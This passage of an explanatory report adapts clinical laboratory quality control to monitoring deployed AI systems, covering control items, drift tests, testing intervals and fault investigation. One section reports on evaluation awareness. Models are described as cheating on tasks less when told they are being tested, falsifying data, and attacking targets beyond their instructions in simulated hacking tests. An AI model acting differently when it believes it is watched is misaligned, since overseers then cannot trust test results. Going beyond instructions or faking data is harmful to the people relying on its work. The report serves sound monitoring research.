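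Questions from live use come without known correct answers. For the radiology tool, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* examines whether several open-source language models can supply them by reading the radiologist's report on each scan and taking a majority vote. This is possible because a radiologist reads every scan. Experts don't check most chatbot answers, so a team has to pay people to grade them or use a model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that models screen all the answers and people review those the models flag. Reviewers would then miss any errors the models didn't flag, so they should also review a random sample of the unflagged answers.

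To decide whether a difference between two periods is more than chance, a team can use a two-sample test. Dolin and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that medical AI needs such tests because current monitoring is mostly manual and sporadic. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose testing first whether the data have changed and then, if so, whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin τ:

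$$H_0: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} \le \tau \qquad H_1: M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}} > \tau$$

Here *M* is a measure such as accuracy, and τ has the same role as the allowable error described earlier. One way to compare the inputs themselves is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used to compare a model's answers.

The average score can stay level while answers get worse for one group of users and better for another. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest recording whether each answer was correct and testing whether the distribution of correct and incorrect answers across users has changed. In a hospital, this test might reveal that errors had become concentrated among older patients. The test needs many graded answers, especially if the team records many details about each user.

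Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude language models and other generative systems, and their sequence of tests would need to change for such systems. A performance test that runs only after the data have changed would never start if the provider introduced a fault into the serving stack while users' requests stayed the same. For a deployed language model, the team should therefore test inputs and performance independently.

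### Late outcomes and outcomes that the prediction changes

A team may not learn whether an answer was right until long after the user receives it. If an algorithm predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital needs at least a month to find out how accurate today's predictions were. Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well it predicts survival for five days, so that the hospital can detect a decline sooner. Similarly, an AI team might count how often users rephrase a question, undo an edit or click a thumbs-down button.

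Substitutes like these can mislead. The small number of users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update in a trial seemed to like it. The company believes that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Interruption rates can mislead too, because users interrupt Claude Code more often as they gain experience. A team that charted interruptions could get an alarm just because its users had become more skilled. Charting new and experienced users separately would help.

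A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond with fluids or drugs and prevent the episode, the warning looks like a mistake. Suppose the algorithm issues 100 warnings, 80 of which would have been followed by an episode if nobody had acted. If treatment prevents half of those episodes, only 40 warnings appear correct, and more effective treatment would lower that number further.

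With Control Tower, the bias could go the other way, because the model predicts consultations with the palliative care team and that same team monitors the model's scores. A high score may prompt a consultation, and the prediction then counts as correct whether or not the patient needed one. The outcome data, which the Mayo team never collected, would therefore also have been hard to interpret.

The best statistical solution is to withhold predictions from a random group of patients and compare, but this raises ethical problems. Hospitals can instead try to estimate what would have happened without the prediction, using methods that depend on strong assumptions. Feng and colleagues conclude that no definitive solution exists. Language models have the same problem whenever users act on their advice. If a chatbot warns a user that a program will crash and the user rewrites it, nobody will learn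 whether the warning was right. Control items avoid this problem because nobody acts on the answers.

### Limits on reading conversations

Monitoring live traffic means processing users' messages, which may include medical details or trade secrets. The studies of Claude use a privacy-preserving system in which Claude classifies the conversations and researchers see only grouped results. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic says it can't inspect the underlying data by hand, so it checks the classifications against internal data where possible. Without reading the conversations, it is difficult for researchers to tell whether Claude has started misclassifying them in new ways.

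Grouping also hides rare events. When Anthropic analyzes how customers' agents use tools, it leaves out any group with too few actions or customers. This protects privacy, but a new problem at two or three companies could be missing from the results. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API requests to the same session, so it may see each step an agent takes without being able to tell whether the whole task succeeded.

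A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be in a better position, since it can often follow whole sessions and may have permission to read some of them. Hospitals can keep patients' data in-house by running open-source models on their own computers, as with the radiology reports. Others can ask users to volunteer conversations, although the volunteers may not be typical.

Even aggregate data, such as topic counts, can be enough to keep the control items relevant. If the counts show that users have started asking about a new subject, the team can write items on it without copying anyone's messages. The new items need their own baseline, but that baseline can't show how well the system handled the subject before the team noticed it.

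## When the model or its provider can recognise the test

A control item can also mislead, even when users' requests stay the same, if the system handles it differently from a real request. Laboratories have the same problem with their control material, so they want it to be commutable, meaning that it reacts to a change in the instrument just as patients' samples do.

### When the control and the patients disagree

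Control material may behave differently from a patient's sample because manufacturers stabilise it and adjust its concentrations with additives, as Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022) explain in *Internal quality control*. The difference can appear when a laboratory opens a new lot of reagent, the chemical that reacts with the substance being measured.

Suppose the instrument's control, which has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 5, reads 262 twice in a row with the new reagent. This triggers the 2-2s rule. But the reagent may be reacting to an additive in the control that patients' blood doesn't contain, in which case the patients' results are as accurate as before and the alarm is false. If a technician recalibrates the instrument to bring the control back to 250, the patients' results will then be about 12 too low. The new reagent could also read patients' samples 12 too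 high while the additive cancels the error in the control. The control would then stay at 250 while doctors received wrong results.

To find out, the laboratory can measure stored patient samples with both lots. With 20 samples, the average difference between the lots has a standard error of about 1.6, so a shift of 12 would be unmistakable. If the patients' results haven't shifted, the laboratory keeps the reagent and recalculates the control's mean.

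Some organisations avoid the problem by freezing human samples at −80 °C without processing them further. Ricós and colleagues note that this material is difficult to prepare in large enough amounts for daily use and expensive to store. Text doesn't spoil, so an AI team can keep a real question indefinitely and send it as often as it likes.

Control items meet the matching requirement if a fault lowers their scores by about as much as it lowers the quality of users' answers, and a change that doesn't affect users doesn't affect the scores. An item can meet this requirement for one fault but not for another. For instance, no question sent through the API could have met it for the reasoning bug in Claude Code. A team can fix many mismatches by giving its items the same route, tools and length as real requests. It has less control over whether the model responds differently to text that looks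 like a test, or whether the provider serves such text differently.

### How well models tell tests from real use

Nolan (2025) reports in *'I think you're testing me'* that during a 2025 safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the researchers that it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about it. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

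The simplest way to measure it is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test:

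$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

*K* is the number of questions, and *v*ₖ is 1 if the answer to question *k* points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. The AUC, here the chance that a test transcript scores higher than a real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest closed model from each company did best. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and others, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

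Small differences between such figures mean little. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them, and that a poor choice of questions could lower the AUC by up to 0.08. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also shows only whether it can recognise a test when asked, and canary evaluations don't include that question.

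Another method is to look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead. In all six models examined, it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7.

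OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares how often models' reasoning shows evaluation awareness in a very realistic setting. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new last turn for each conversation. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure isn't a fair baseline for Astra because the original traffic came from a mix of models. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a model had to tell the real ending from Astra's. It wrongly picked Astra's 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

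Contrived tests produce much higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of how the model would otherwise behave, because evaluation awareness was so common and testing lasted only a few days.

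According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is not enough to support that conclusion.

### The bias depends on a difference

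A high rate of recognition doesn't by itself make a control item misleading. Let ρ be the share of requests that the model treats as tests, and *d* the amount by which its score rises when it does so. If everything else is equal, the control score exceeds the live score by

$$\text{bias} = (\rho_{\text{control}} - \rho_{\text{live}})\,d$$

The bias is zero if the model takes real requests for tests just as often, or if it behaves the same either way.

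Some developers therefore measure ρ in both places. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, where Beam sometimes pointed out the trick. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute runs real tasks through the test software. If the task looks artificial, the model will probably react the same way in real use, so the test is still representative. If the simulated tools reveal the test, the model's reaction occurs only in the test, and the testers need to improve their software.

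### Does recognition change the answers?

The size of *d* is harder to establish. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by a researcher who writes as peralice, describes a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the main comparison used one task.

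Other evidence suggests smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, who found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has only a limited effect on its behaviour. It also cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. In OpenAI's replays, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage in the replays, although unstated awareness might. However, Li and colleagues list several experiments in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness.

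Developers don't always publish how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which testers need to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 43% of transcripts received a high score for internal evaluation awareness that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

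A model may also behave worse in a test if it infers that its actions have no real consequences, so recognising the test can bias the result in either direction. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks, the model attacked targets outside its instructions and often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. The institute couldn't tell how far this reasoning explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be simulated, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so the same behaviour can occur in real use.

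*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. A model is therefore more likely to recognise the control items for refusals, honesty and tool permissions as tests than a question about the total on an invoice.

A team can estimate *d* for its own items by running each one with and without a line saying that it is a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Fable 5.2, the team needs about 34 runs of each version. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% with the same probability, it needs nearly 700. A result near zero may mean that the model behaves consistently, or that it already recognises the item as a test without the extra line.

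### What frozen weights imply

If the weights are frozen, the model's tendency to recognise a particular item won't change unless something around the weights does. The bias may then be large but constant, and a control chart only has to detect changes. Let *N* be the score when the model doesn't treat the item as a test. The control score is *N* + ρ*d*, and it changes by

$$\Delta C = \Delta N + \rho\,\Delta d + d'\,\Delta\rho$$

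where ρ is the old rate of recognition and *d*′ the new effect. If ρ and *d* stay the same, only the first term is left, and the chart shows the whole change in ordinary behaviour even though its level is wrong. A team could use such a chart to detect a decline, but not to tell a regulator how often the system misbehaves.

The second term matters when a fault affects only ordinary behaviour. Suppose the model treats 40% of runs as tests and works so carefully in those that a bad new instruction makes no difference. If the instruction lowers *N* by 10 points, the control score falls by only 6. If the model treated 90% of runs as tests, the score would fall by 1 point, which few charts would detect.

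The third term is the most troublesome, because ρ can change even when the weights are frozen. Apollo's two figures for Astra differ by 9.5 points, and the only reported difference is the effort setting. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention a test, so ρ itself may have changed by less. If it did change by 9.5 points, and *d* were 27 points, as the cheating rates for Fable 5.2 suggest, raising the effort setting would improve the control score by about 2.6 points. These numbers come from different models and only give a sense of scale, but a 2.6-point improvement would nearly hide a 3-point decline. Conversely, a provider that lowered the default effort, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, could lower the score and cause a false alarm.

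Other parts of the scaffolding could also affect whether the model recognises a test. Stored notes may show that an account asks the same questions every morning. If the system prompt contains today's date, an unchanged item set in March 2026 will look stranger each month.

Where the provider shows the model's reasoning, it would therefore help to chart the share of runs in which that reasoning mentions a test. If this share and the pass rate jump on the same day, the team should rerun the items in a more natural setting before concluding that the system has improved or declined. A change of model may alter both ρ and *d*, so the team can't carry over its earlier estimate of the bias.

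### Special treatment by the provider

A provider could also handle monitoring queries differently from users' requests. Chauvin and colleagues, who track the probabilities of a single token, describe this as a weakness of their method. A provider might identify the queries and answer only those consistently, or cache the probabilities and keep returning the old ones. They report no case of either. They argue that a cache for all requests would need too much memory, and that testers could get around a cache for short requests by using longer prompts. Both practices could create inconsistencies that somebody might notice, and discovery would damage a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

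A provider might also refuse very short requests. Chauvin and colleagues date OpenAI's 16-token minimum on OpenRouter to between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025. Neither the error message nor the timing shows why it was introduced. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, requesting 16 tokens raises the cost of hourly monitoring from about $0.14 to $1.70 a year, so the test is still cheap if the service returns the probabilities with longer answers.

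A provider may treat test queries differently without intending to mislead anyone. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might serve different versions of a model depending on the query's characteristics. A test that sends only "x" would then measure the version that handles trivial requests, while users with long documents get another.

Some laboratories have deliberately given proficiency samples special treatment. A laboratory might assign them to its best technician, or measure each one four times and report the average. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the laboratory appears twice as precise as it is on patients' samples. US federal rules therefore require staff to test proficiency samples with the regular workload, using routine methods and no more repeats than a patient's sample would get.

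### Blind controls and other remedies

Ricós and colleagues consider blindness one of the main characteristics of external control. They object to the name "internal-external control" for commercial material that laboratories run openly before comparing results, because the staff know which samples are controls. An AI team can make its test items harder to recognise in several ways, but each makes the scores less comparable over time.

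The team can start with real requests, if users consent to their reuse. These match real use better than invented questions, although the users who agree may not be typical and someone still has to write the answer keys. For an agent, the original files and tools may no longer be available. OpenAI had to simulate the tools in its replays, which may be one reason the judge could often pick out the real ending. Requests also go out of date, and each replacement needs to overlap with the old set.

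Some laboratories avoid a permanent control set by measuring patients' samples twice and charting the average difference, which should be zero. An AI team could resend last month's requests and compare each new answer with the old one. This detects a sudden fault well, but a slow decline produces only a small difference each month, so the team should also keep some requests for comparisons over longer periods.

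Paraphrasing makes it harder for a provider or a cache to match the exact text of a test item. A team can keep a fixed template and change the names, figures and wording on each run. Scores then vary more between runs because some versions are harder than others. In the earlier example of 200 items, suppose the system passes new wordings of the 140 easy items only 95% of the time on average. The mean then falls from 80% to 76.5%, and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 2.0 points. The team could correct for differences in difficulty by measuring a fixed bank of versions in advance.

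Paraphrasing may not stop the model from recognising a test. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with newly generated ones, and could still detect which family of models had written the original. If traces of a text's origin survive that much replacement, changing a few names in a test probably won't hide that it is a test.

Sending items through ordinary accounts prevents a provider from singling out a known tester's account. But ordinary accounts store memories, and providers may enrol them in experiments with new features, so two accounts can give different results on the same day. Using several accounts reveals such differences but widens the control limits. The team also needs to check that the provider's terms allow the testing.

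A company that runs its own product on someone else's model can insert control items among its customers' requests at irregular times, without any label that the model or provider can see. A hospital can test its laboratory the same way, by sending a sample from a ward under an invented patient's name. The company must keep a private list of these items so it can exclude them from its usage figures, and it must make sure that an agent can't act on them, for instance by paying an invented invoice. It also gives up control over the time and server load of each run.

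Running the same items both openly and blindly directly measures special treatment. If each daily score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the average difference over ten days has a standard error of about 0.7, so a gap of 2 points would be fairly clear. The comparison can't show whether a gap comes from the provider's handling or from the model's reaction to the surrounding context. It also can't reveal a bias that both versions share, such as one caused by an item whose wording always looks like a test.

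To find such a bias, the team has to compare control scores with graded samples of live answers to similar requests. Real requests make this comparison noisier, and its result can shift if the requests get harder or easier. In a short LessWrong post, Joey KL proposes gradual deployment and beta testing as an additional layer of safety assurance, because tests that capable models can't distinguish from real use are so hard to build. A trial with a small share of users avoids artificial questions, but its results depend on who takes part and what the team measures, as with OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

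## Schedules, alarms, correction and responsibility

If an instrument passes its morning control but develops a fault at noon, the laboratory may report wrong results until it runs the next control. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* lists this risk among the main weaknesses of traditional quality control. Canary evaluation has the same weakness, so a team has to decide how often to test and what to do about the answers users received between tests.

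### How laboratories choose the interval

Until about a decade ago, laboratories mostly scheduled controls by habit. *Analytical Sigma metrics* jokingly calls a daily control "planet-based", because its timing depends on the Earth's rotation and not on patients' needs. *Rationale for using insensitive quality control rules for today's hematology analyzers* reports that, of 50 hospital laboratories that worked around the clock, 46% ran their blood-count controls three times a day, 34% twice, 14% four times and 6% once.

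Giannoli and colleagues want laboratories to base the interval on risk instead. A laboratory should keep the series, meaning the patient results between two controls, short if the method is unreliable, if a wrong result could do serious harm or if doctors will act on it immediately. The series should also be short if staff can't repeat the test later, as with blood gases, because they couldn't correct the results after discovering a fault. AI agents that delete files or send payments raise a similar problem.

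Events such as a calibration, a replaced part, certain breakdowns or a new lot of reagent end a series, however short it is, and the laboratory has to run controls before it continues. For a new lot of reagent, Giannoli and colleagues advise against relying on a single control measurement and recommend testing at least three patient samples as well.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a case that shows why an AI team should also use fresh material after such an event. When a breast-screening clinic upgraded the software of its mammography machine, the separate AI tool that read the images began to flag nearly 50% of them, three times as many as before, because the upgrade had changed their contrast and processing. The clinic fixed this by setting a new threshold for the AI. A fixed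 set of control items would have missed the fault, because stored images from before the upgrade would have given the same results as always.

### Parvin's measure

In 2008, Curt Parvin proposed a measure that combines the interval between controls with their ability to detect a fault. The measure is the expected number of unreliable results a laboratory reports because of a fault before a control detects it. The equations were difficult, and few laboratories used them until 2016, when other researchers began turning them into charts.

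A simplified version is enough to plan a canary evaluation. Let *N* be the number of answers between two control runs, *d* the share of answers that the fault makes wrong, and *P* the chance that one run detects it. On average, the fault begins halfway between two runs and gets past 1/*P* − 1 of them, so the expected number of extra wrong answers is

$$E = d\,N\left(\frac{1}{P} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

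If the team then corrects every answer since the last run that passed, the number left uncorrected is *E* multiplied by 1 − *P*.

The table applies this to a system that answers 10,000 requests a day. The team tests it once a day with the earlier set of 200 items, whose score has a standard deviation of 2 points, and raises an alarm at three standard deviations. The figures assume that users' answers get worse by as much as the control score does.

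| Fall in the pass rate | Chance of detection per run | Extra wrong answers before the alarm | Left after correcting everything since the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% | 8,700 | 8,500 |
| 4 points | 16% | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| 6 points | 50% | 900 | 450 |
| 12 points | 99.9% | 600 | 1 |

The smallest fault does the most damage because it lasts for weeks. A CUSUM chart detects a fall of one standard deviation in about 10 runs, so adding one would reduce the 8,700 to about 2,000.

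Running all the items twice as often would halve the number of wrong answers before the alarm but double the cost. The team could instead split the items into two daily runs of 100 items each. If the scatter comes only from the items, the standard deviation rises to 2.8 points. The number of wrong answers before the alarm then falls from 600 to 370 for the 12-point fault but rises from 900 to 1,400 for the 6-point fault. Smaller, more frequent tests are therefore better for large faults but worse for small ones.

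### A schedule and its cost

A reasonable schedule uses both kinds of test:

| When | What to run | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | A test for change that needs no grading, such as one token after "x" | A replaced model or altered serving software |
| Every day | A small graded set, sent through the product itself | Large faults anywhere in the deployed system |
| After any change of prompt, tool, model version or serving software | The full suite, with some fresh requests | Small losses and side effects |
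| After an hourly alarm, and otherwise about once a month | The full suite | Changes that nobody announced |

The website described in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* follows a similar pattern. In November 2026 it sent canary questions to popular models every hour, ran coding tests every four hours, and tested reasoning and tool use daily. It keeps a separate statistical detector for each kind of test and does not combine their scores.

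With log-probability tracking, the hourly test can cost as little as cents a year. For graded questions, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark of about 100 everyday tasks that is run daily on models from seven companies. A complete run costs less than $50, so a year of daily runs costs at most about $18,000. During two weeks in August 2026, the scores moved enough from day to day to change the ranking of the models, although with so few tasks some of that movement was probably chance. DailyBench, a smaller project, reportedly tested five models four times a day for about $5 a day, or 25 cents per model per run, and ended after 40 days.

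Large suites are too expensive to run every day. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, cost more than $2,829, so daily runs would cost over $1 million a year. A collection of nine benchmarks cost $40,000 to run once on nine models.

Extra tests can still save money if faults are common. *Design of Cost-Effective QC Procedures for Clinical Chemistry Assays*, a 1988 paper, works through an example with 30 patient samples per batch. Doubling the controls from two to four lowered the total cost when 10% of batches had a fault, because the laboratory wasted less work, but two controls were cheaper when only 1% had a fault.

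An AI team can use the same reasoning to choose an interval. Let *c* be the cost of one run, λ the number of faults per day and *b* the cost of leaving a fault in place for a day. Adding the daily cost of testing to the expected cost of faults, and minimising the sum, gives an interval in days of

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda\, b\left(\frac{1}{P}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

For example, a run might cost $10 and faults might occur twice a year. If a fault produces 800 extra wrong answers a day, each costing somebody 50 cents, *b* is $400. With an 84% chance of detection, the team should test about every 2.6 days. If each wrong answer costs $5 instead, it should test about every 0.8 days, so ten times the harm justifies testing only about three times as often. The fault rate λ is much higher just after a change to the system, so the team should test then rather than wait for the next scheduled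 run.

### When a control fails

Suppose the 200-item set scores 72%, eight points or four standard deviations below its baseline of 80%. A laboratory would stop reporting results for the affected test. Some laboratories always hold results until the next control has passed, which *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* calls bracketed control. An AI team can likewise hold output that isn't urgent, such as overnight summaries of a day's records, until the next check passes. Chatbot users can't wait that long, so the team needs a fallback for them, such as the previous prompt, another model or human staff. For low-stakes uses, warning users and carrying on may be enough.

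The team should run control items on the fallback too, or it may replace a known fault with an unknown one. It may also have no good model to fall back on. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for managing medical AI, simulates 11 rounds of updates to a sepsis predictor. In the last round, the model in use triggered an alarm, and its intended replacement detected only 43% of sepsis cases, below the minimum of 65%. A hospital in that position would need a fallback that doesn't use AI.

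Next, the team repeats the run once, in new sessions, and judges the result by a rule it wrote in advance. It could treat the alarm as confirmed if the repeat also scores more than two standard deviations below the baseline. A repeat scores that low about 2% of the time if nothing has changed, and 84% of the time if the true average has fallen by three standard deviations.

Repeating the run until it passes would defeat the purpose of the control. After a fall of three standard deviations, each run has an even chance of landing inside the three-deviation limits, so a team that allows itself four repeats has a 94% chance of getting a pass from a faulty system. Even a pass under the fixed rule doesn't cancel the original result. Giannoli and colleagues recommend including the original value when calculating the laboratory's normal scatter, provided nobody changed anything between the two measurements.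 With AI, the repeat may have passed because it reached a server without the fault, so the team should run the items again later that day.

If the repeat confirms the alarm, the team checks the grader by regrading saved answers. Somebody should also read the answers that used to pass and now fail. An eight-point drop means at least 16 such answers, which one person can probably read in an hour.

To find the cause, the team restores one old component at a time in the faulty system and reruns the items. It might bring back last week's prompt, the previous software version or the old effort setting, or replace live documents with stored copies. With two runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 2 points, so an 8-point recovery would be easy to see. If there are many possible causes, the team can restore half of them at once, then keep halving the group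 that contains the cause. Sixteen changes then take four rounds, if a single change is responsible.

Sometimes a combination of changes causes a fault. Anthropic found that the brevity instruction of April 2026, combined with other prompt changes, reduced the quality of Claude Code's programming. Adding the instruction alone to an old prompt might not have revealed the drop. It is therefore safer to test suspected changes by removing them from the faulty system than by adding them to a healthy one.

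If restoring everything under the team's control doesn't help, the fault probably lies with the provider. The team can then send the provider the failed requests with their times and settings. Anthropic says users' reports, including posts with specific, reproducible examples, enabled it to find the April faults.

After correcting the fault, the team runs the full suite, since the correction may have damaged something else. The team shouldn't lower the chart's centre line to 72% to stop the alarms. Giannoli and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a laboratory to reset a control's target without investigating why the values moved.

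### Looking back

The team also has to deal with the answers the system has already given. If the team tests only on Monday and Thursday mornings, and the system passes on Monday but fails on Thursday, three days of answers are suspect, which is 30,000 answers at 10,000 requests a day. If the fault was present for all three days, about 8,400 of those answers are wrong, including 6,000 that would have been wrong without it. The team usually can't tell which errors the fault caused, but it has reason to correct all of them.

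The system may already have been faulty when it passed on Monday, because a single run misses a fault of this size about 16% of the time. The team should therefore also sample answers from the previous week. Grading 600 answers from each day gives the difference between two days a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to show roughly when an eight-point fall began. The hourly tests may narrow down the start without extra work. If one of them detected a change at 2 a.m. on Wednesday and the control failed at 8 a.m. on Thursday, the most suspect answers are the 12,500 or so given in those 30 hours.

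Giannoli and colleagues mention three ways laboratories choose how many old samples to retest: 10% of the series, the square root of its size, or working backward until the errors stop. For 30,000 answers, the first two give 3,000 and 173. A random sample helps the team estimate the damage but leaves most of the wrong answers uncorrected, so the team should also review every answer of the most dangerous kinds. If 2% of the 30,000 requests concern doses of medicine, that means reviewing 600 answers.

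When a laboratory retests a sample, it ignores differences of up to 2.8 standard deviations from the original result. The difference between two measurements has a standard deviation √2 times that of one measurement, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8, so larger differences occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the difference is larger and the error could affect the patient's treatment, staff issue a new report and speak to the doctor.

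After a repair, an AI team has to grade the stored answers that users received, because sending the questions again would only test the repaired system. The team can't do this if the company deletes its logs after a day. The company should keep logs for at least the longest gap between full test suite runs plus the time an investigation takes, and record the version of each component with every answer. Privacy rules may not allow this for all conversations, but the company can at least tell affected users what went wrong and when.

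Anthropic's April announcement gives the dates of each fault, and the company reset usage limits for all subscribers. The announcement doesn't mention any review of the code that Claude Code wrote during those weeks. Customers were probably better placed to review that code, since they had it and knew which parts mattered.

### The measures Anthropic announced

Anthropic responded to the April faults with several new controls, most of which have a counterpart in the laboratory:

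| Measure | Laboratory counterpart | Fault it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt | Controls after a new lot of reagent | The brevity instruction |
| Continued removal of prompt lines one at a time | Changing one component to find a cause | The brevity instruction |
| More staff using the exact public version | Testing by the same route as patients' samples | Possibly the reasoning bug |
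| A trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less intelligent | Running old and new lots side by side | The lower effort setting |
| Better automated code review | None | The reasoning bug |

Anthropic also built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes. It added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.

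These measures would probably have stopped the brevity instruction. It is less clear that they would have stopped the reasoning bug. The bug came from a change meant to save users money, and staff might not have recognised that the change could make the model less intelligent, in which case it would have skipped the trial period. Even with the gradual release, the bug would have appeared only when somebody resumed an idle session. Anthropic already knew that the lower effort setting slightly reduced quality, so a gradual release would have helped mainly by showing how users felt about it.

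Anthropic runs all the new evaluations in response to changes it makes deliberately. Regular runs of control items on the public version of Claude Code would also catch changes that nobody expected to matter. Anthropic promised continuous evaluations of its production systems after the faults of 2025, but it didn't specify in the April announcement whether those cover Claude Code's scaffolding.

### Who can do what

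No single organisation can see the whole of most deployed systems. When a hospital or company builds a product on a developer's model, the work divides roughly as follows:

| | Model developer | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Routing, chips, numerical code, sampling, safety classifiers | Its own prompts, tools, documents and memory |
| Knows about users | Complaints from many customers | What its own users ask and what happens afterwards |
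| Can test | Each type of server separately | The complete product |
| Can correct | The serving stack | The scaffolding, or its choice of model |
| Should tell the other | When it changes something, and which models are affected | Which requests failed, and when |

Another company, such as a cloud provider, may also sit between the hospital and the AI vendor. The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK professional body for radiologists and cancer doctors, warns that a platform supplier may hold the performance dashboards and logs that a hospital needs. Hospitals should settle in advance who does what.

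The college's guidance of March 2026 is the most practical of three recent statements by professional bodies. It recommends that each department name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director, and list its AI devices with their software versions and installation dates. Departments should also compare the devices' output with a reference such as pathology results, and monitor it especially closely after updates. In one hypothetical example, disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% of cases, and the department reviews those cases and monitors more closely until it understands why. The college lets each department set the frequency of audits and the thresholds for action according to the risk. The guidance doesn't cover language-model tools.

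The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, had no formal guideline on monitoring AI as of December 2025. Albert (2025) reports that its AI committee was preparing a guide to submit for publication in 2026. The committee's chair, Matthew Hanna of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, said everyone agreed that monitoring was needed but "we still haven't figured out all the details". He sees arguments for and against daily controls. His centre runs them on a tool that measures stains in tissue, and checks that tool and others monthly. For some tools, it also aims to repeat a test with known answers at least every six months.

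The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) goes furthest in recommending the laboratory as a model. In its policy brief *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, Clarke, Bunch and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should extend the laboratory's existing quality system to AI instead of inventing a new one. They call for continuous monitoring after deployment, stricter oversight where the risk to patients is higher, and a group of qualified people accountable for each stage, but they set no intervals or limits. They also want payment for AI to cover the cost of monitoring, since hospitals otherwise have an incentive to deploy tools quickly and skip the checks. An association of laboratory professionals has an interest in giving laboratories a larger role, but paying for monitoring is sensible whoever does it.

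### Legal duties

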